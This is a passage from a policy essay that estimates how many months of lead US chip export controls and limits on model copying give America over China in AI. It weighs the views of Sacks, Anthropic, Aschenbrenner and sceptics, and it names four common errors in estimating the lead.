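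| Case | L0 | L1 | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying (the case above) | 9 | 12 | Redundant | Decisive | Insufficient |
| Copying continues | 4 | 7 | Decisive | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Faster progress | 5.3 | 7.1 | Decisive | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Denial has failed | 9 | 9 | Redundant | Insufficient | Insufficient |

Copying matters most because it shortens the lead by five months, while denial adds only three, and because it changes the answer for two of the three required leads. The row with copying is also closest to the current estimates of about 4.5 months without denial and seven with it.

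Denial might itself reduce copying because, as Anthropic points out, Chinese developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. If the chip shortage were severe enough to make distillation harder, denial would add more than three months. Chinese developers' delays after the November rule are only weak evidence that the shortage is already that severe.

The effect of faster progress depends on whether the required lead, N, is a period of time or a gap in capability. A hospital needs the same number of months to replace its old equipment however fast AI improves, so a shorter lead protects it less. But if a purpose requires models that are better by a certain amount, faster progress shortens the required and actual leads in the same proportion. A required lead of ten months becomes 5.9 months, which lies between 5.3 and 7.1, so denial remains decisive. These figures don't account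 for the possibility that a follower with fewer chips falls further behind once AI does the research.

None of the three changes puts 24 months within reach.

If denial stops working after three years, whether the lead is large enough depends on when it is needed. A purpose that requires a ten-month lead can be met if it arises in the second year but not if it arises in the fifth. If it is equally likely to arise in any of the next ten years, there is a 30% chance that it arises while denial still works. If every month of lead is instead worth the same, the danger is that officials keep controls that no longer work. Paying for six years of controls to get three years of benefit doubles what each month of lead must be worth to justify the cost, from about $17 billion to $33 billion.

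Harithas expects denial to become more effective over time. He argues that China can pool smuggled, modified and domestic chips to match the largest American training clusters when he wrote, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters several times larger. By 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips, and he doubts that China could get that many from these sources. On that view, denial adds little to the lead until frontier training needs more chips than China can pool, and a great deal afterwards. The forecasts of Huawei's output are consistent with this view until 2028, but they differ on whether the American advantage keeps growing after that.

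### Sacks: every month counts

David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" implies the version of the rule in which each additional month of lead has about the same value. The best argument for this version is that a country uses a lead for many purposes at once. One company needs two months to patch its systems and another needs eleven, and some safety tests take weeks while others take half a year. Each purpose has its own threshold, but the total value of meeting hundreds of them rises fairly evenly as the lead grows.

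Sacks made the remark on television on 8 June 2026 while arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was not defending chip controls.

Sacks had wanted to sell China more chips. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reported that he wanted to withhold the best chips but compete with Huawei for market share. In December 2025 he backed President Trump's decision to sell China the H200, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He argued that "selling not the best but lagging chips" would take customers from Huawei, as quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025). He also thought Beijing had recognized this strategy and was keeping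 the chips out.

These positions are consistent only if the sales add more months to the lead later than they take away now. Some officials believed Huawei could already offer comparable systems by linking hundreds of weaker processors. If so, the H200 would give China little it lacked. But Huawei can make few such systems, and it has more customers than it can supply, so losing some would hardly slow it down now. Sales on the scale considered for 2026 and 2027 would have cut the 2028 lead by about 4.4 months, or half to three-quarters of the six to nine months that Sacks says America has.

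In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander compares how much regulation and chip sales would each shorten the American lead. He estimates that the main American AI safety bills of 2025, which mostly asked companies to publish safety plans and test for dangerous abilities, would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 1% increase shortens the lead by just over a day, and a 10% increase would shorten it by 13 days.

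Alexander also cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that sales of advanced chips could cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute added in 2026 from at least ten to about two. If the sales continued until the two countries' total stocks of compute reached the same ratio, the lead would shrink by about seven months. Anyone who counts lost months against regulation should also count them against chip sales, though the comparison is slightly unfair to Sacks. He was objecting to a regulator that might hold up a model for months, which disclosure rules don't do.

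Sacks also warned in May 2026 that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. For cyber defense, some months of delay matter more than others, because a month helps a company that is still patching much more than one that has finished.

### Anthropic: 12 to 24 months

Anthropic thinks "it may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government acts against smuggling, rented compute and distillation. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI. This estimates the lead the United States could get rather than the lead it needs. Anthropic doesn't explain which rules could be set in 12 months but not in nine.

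Anthropic also wants a lead of more than a few months for safety reasons. If the US and China are nearly tied, it expects companies to release models without proper testing and governments to avoid regulating them. It notes that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. This is a good argument for a comfortable lead, but it doesn't show that the lead has to be a year.

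Anthropic gets even a twelve-month lead only by assuming that the United States can stop nearly all copying. In the worked case, the lead is four months if the government neither denies chips nor stops copying, seven if it only denies chips, nine if it only stops copying, and twelve if it does both. If the government could do only one, stopping copying would add more. A purpose that requires a ten-month lead needs both policies, so success could not be credited to either one alone.

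The upper end of Anthropic's range depends on leads compounding. Anthropic believes they do, and it expects transformative AI by 2028. If it is right about the date, compute denial has to work for only about two more years. But a lead established by 2028 may disappear before it matters if such AI doesn't arrive until the mid-2030s.

### Aschenbrenner: a two-year margin

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in his series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies should have "a healthy lead, say 2 years". He thinks that with only a two-month lead, they would race through an intelligence explosion without pausing to check whether their systems were safe. With a longer lead, they could "cash in" part of it, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment.

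A six-month delay uses up six months of the lead if the follower keeps going at full speed, so either lead in the worked case covers it. A two-year lead would cover four such delays. Aschenbrenner expects a series of dangers, including new weapons, but nobody can say how many delays they would require.

His military argument allows a rough calculation. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years defeated the Iraqi army in a ground war lasting 100 hours. He thinks superintelligent AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which means progress at least ten times as fast as normal. At exactly ten times, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress. If AI speeds up military technology by a factor of a, a 20-year advantage requires

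N = 240 / a months.

At a = 10, N is 24 months, which the United States can't reach in the worked case even with denial. At a = 20, N is 12 months, which it reaches only with denial. From about a = 27 upwards, nine months is enough, and the United States has that without denial. Denial changes the outcome only within a narrow range of speeds, and nobody can predict the speed that closely. The calculation also assumes that factories and armed forces can keep up with the inventions, and the history of fielding weapons gives good reason to doubt this. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

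Aschenbrenner expected most of the two-year lead to come from better algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times as large. By the compute formula, that is a lead of 10 to 20 months. American companies would keep it only if they protected their secrets much better. He expected less from chip controls, which he called prescient, because he thought China had a reasonable chance of making enough adequate chips within a few years and could build power plants faster than the United States. Huawei has so far made far fewer chips than he feared, so denial probably matters more than Situational Awareness implied, but theft threatens his plan as much as before.

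### Why sceptics think a lead of months is worth little

A lead of months may be too short to matter for warships and aircraft, but it is probably long enough to matter for cyber operations. Sceptics who see no value in such a lead have to assume that every important use of AI takes longer to field. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because fielding takes years. Froman, who asked what could happen in a six-month gap, also doubts that anyone will recognise when AI becomes AGI. If he is right, a government can't easily plan its lead around that threshold.

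Other sceptics doubt that denial lengthens the lead at all. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports this view, saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening the controls.

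That evidence concerns only L1, and the gap might have shrunk further without the controls. The two-to-three-month figure is also lower than most measurements, including every gap in Epoch AI's series.

Asia Society also argues that AI has no finish line, because development is continuous and competitors can replicate each advance. It cites the short American nuclear monopoly. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line but still wants a long lead. If there is no finish line, no lead can win the contest outright, but a lead can still be long enough to achieve more limited goals. For example, a hospital is safer if it patches its systems before attackers get a better model, however the wider contest develops.

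A conditional position seems easier to defend than "every month counts" or "months don't matter," partly because it makes clear what evidence should change the policy. Brookings' *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent, the Trump Administration May Be Right* describes a proposal to tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate and China is racing towards it. If superintelligence isn't close, loosening the controls may be right. Under the rule, a long plateau removes the highest-stakes reasons for denying compute, so each month of lead has only modest value to weigh against the downsides.

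### Four common errors

Supporters of the controls often credit them with the whole lead. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) opens with the claim that six years of restrictions "have given the U.S. a commanding lead" in key areas. In the worked case, this error attributes twelve months of the lead to denial instead of three. Denial then looks decisive for a purpose that requires a six-month lead, although the United States would have achieved that purpose without it.

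Money explains much of the rest of the lead. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chan told the House committee that export controls and limited capital together restrict Chinese developers' compute. Lennart Heim of RAND argues that controls affect a whole industry's supply of compute much more than they affect any single training run, so critics are wrong to conclude from one good Chinese model that the controls do nothing.

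A second error is to mix the two measures of the gap. In PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a Chinese company will match the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts Chinese models six months behind. Both could be right, because Sheehan was estimating how long Chinese companies will take to catch up, and Hassabis was probably estimating how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now.

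The mistake matters most when someone takes L0 from one measure and L1 from the other. If the follower moves at three-quarters of the leader's speed, a backward-looking gap of nine months is the same as a forward-looking gap of twelve. Comparing the two would make it seem that denial had added three months when it had added none. For most purposes the forward-looking gap is the right measure, because it is the time the leader has to act. It is also how long the leader could halt completely before the follower caught up.

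Planners can also overestimate a lead by ignoring copying. Estimates based on chips alone often come to about a year. In the worked case, a leader that expected twelve months but had only seven might begin a ten-month safety halt and finish three months behind a follower moving at full speed. Stopping one company from copying may not protect the lead. CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has copied a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. This is easy because most Chinese developers release their models openly.

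The last error is to treat a temporary effect as permanent. *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) describes a shift in the debate from whether controls can contain China to "for how long" they can delay it. An estimate of how much lead denial adds should therefore include a date, since three extra months in 2028 may shrink to none by 2032. A temporary effect can still be enough, because if the lead is needed only in 2028, three extra months that last until 2029 are as useful as three that last forever.
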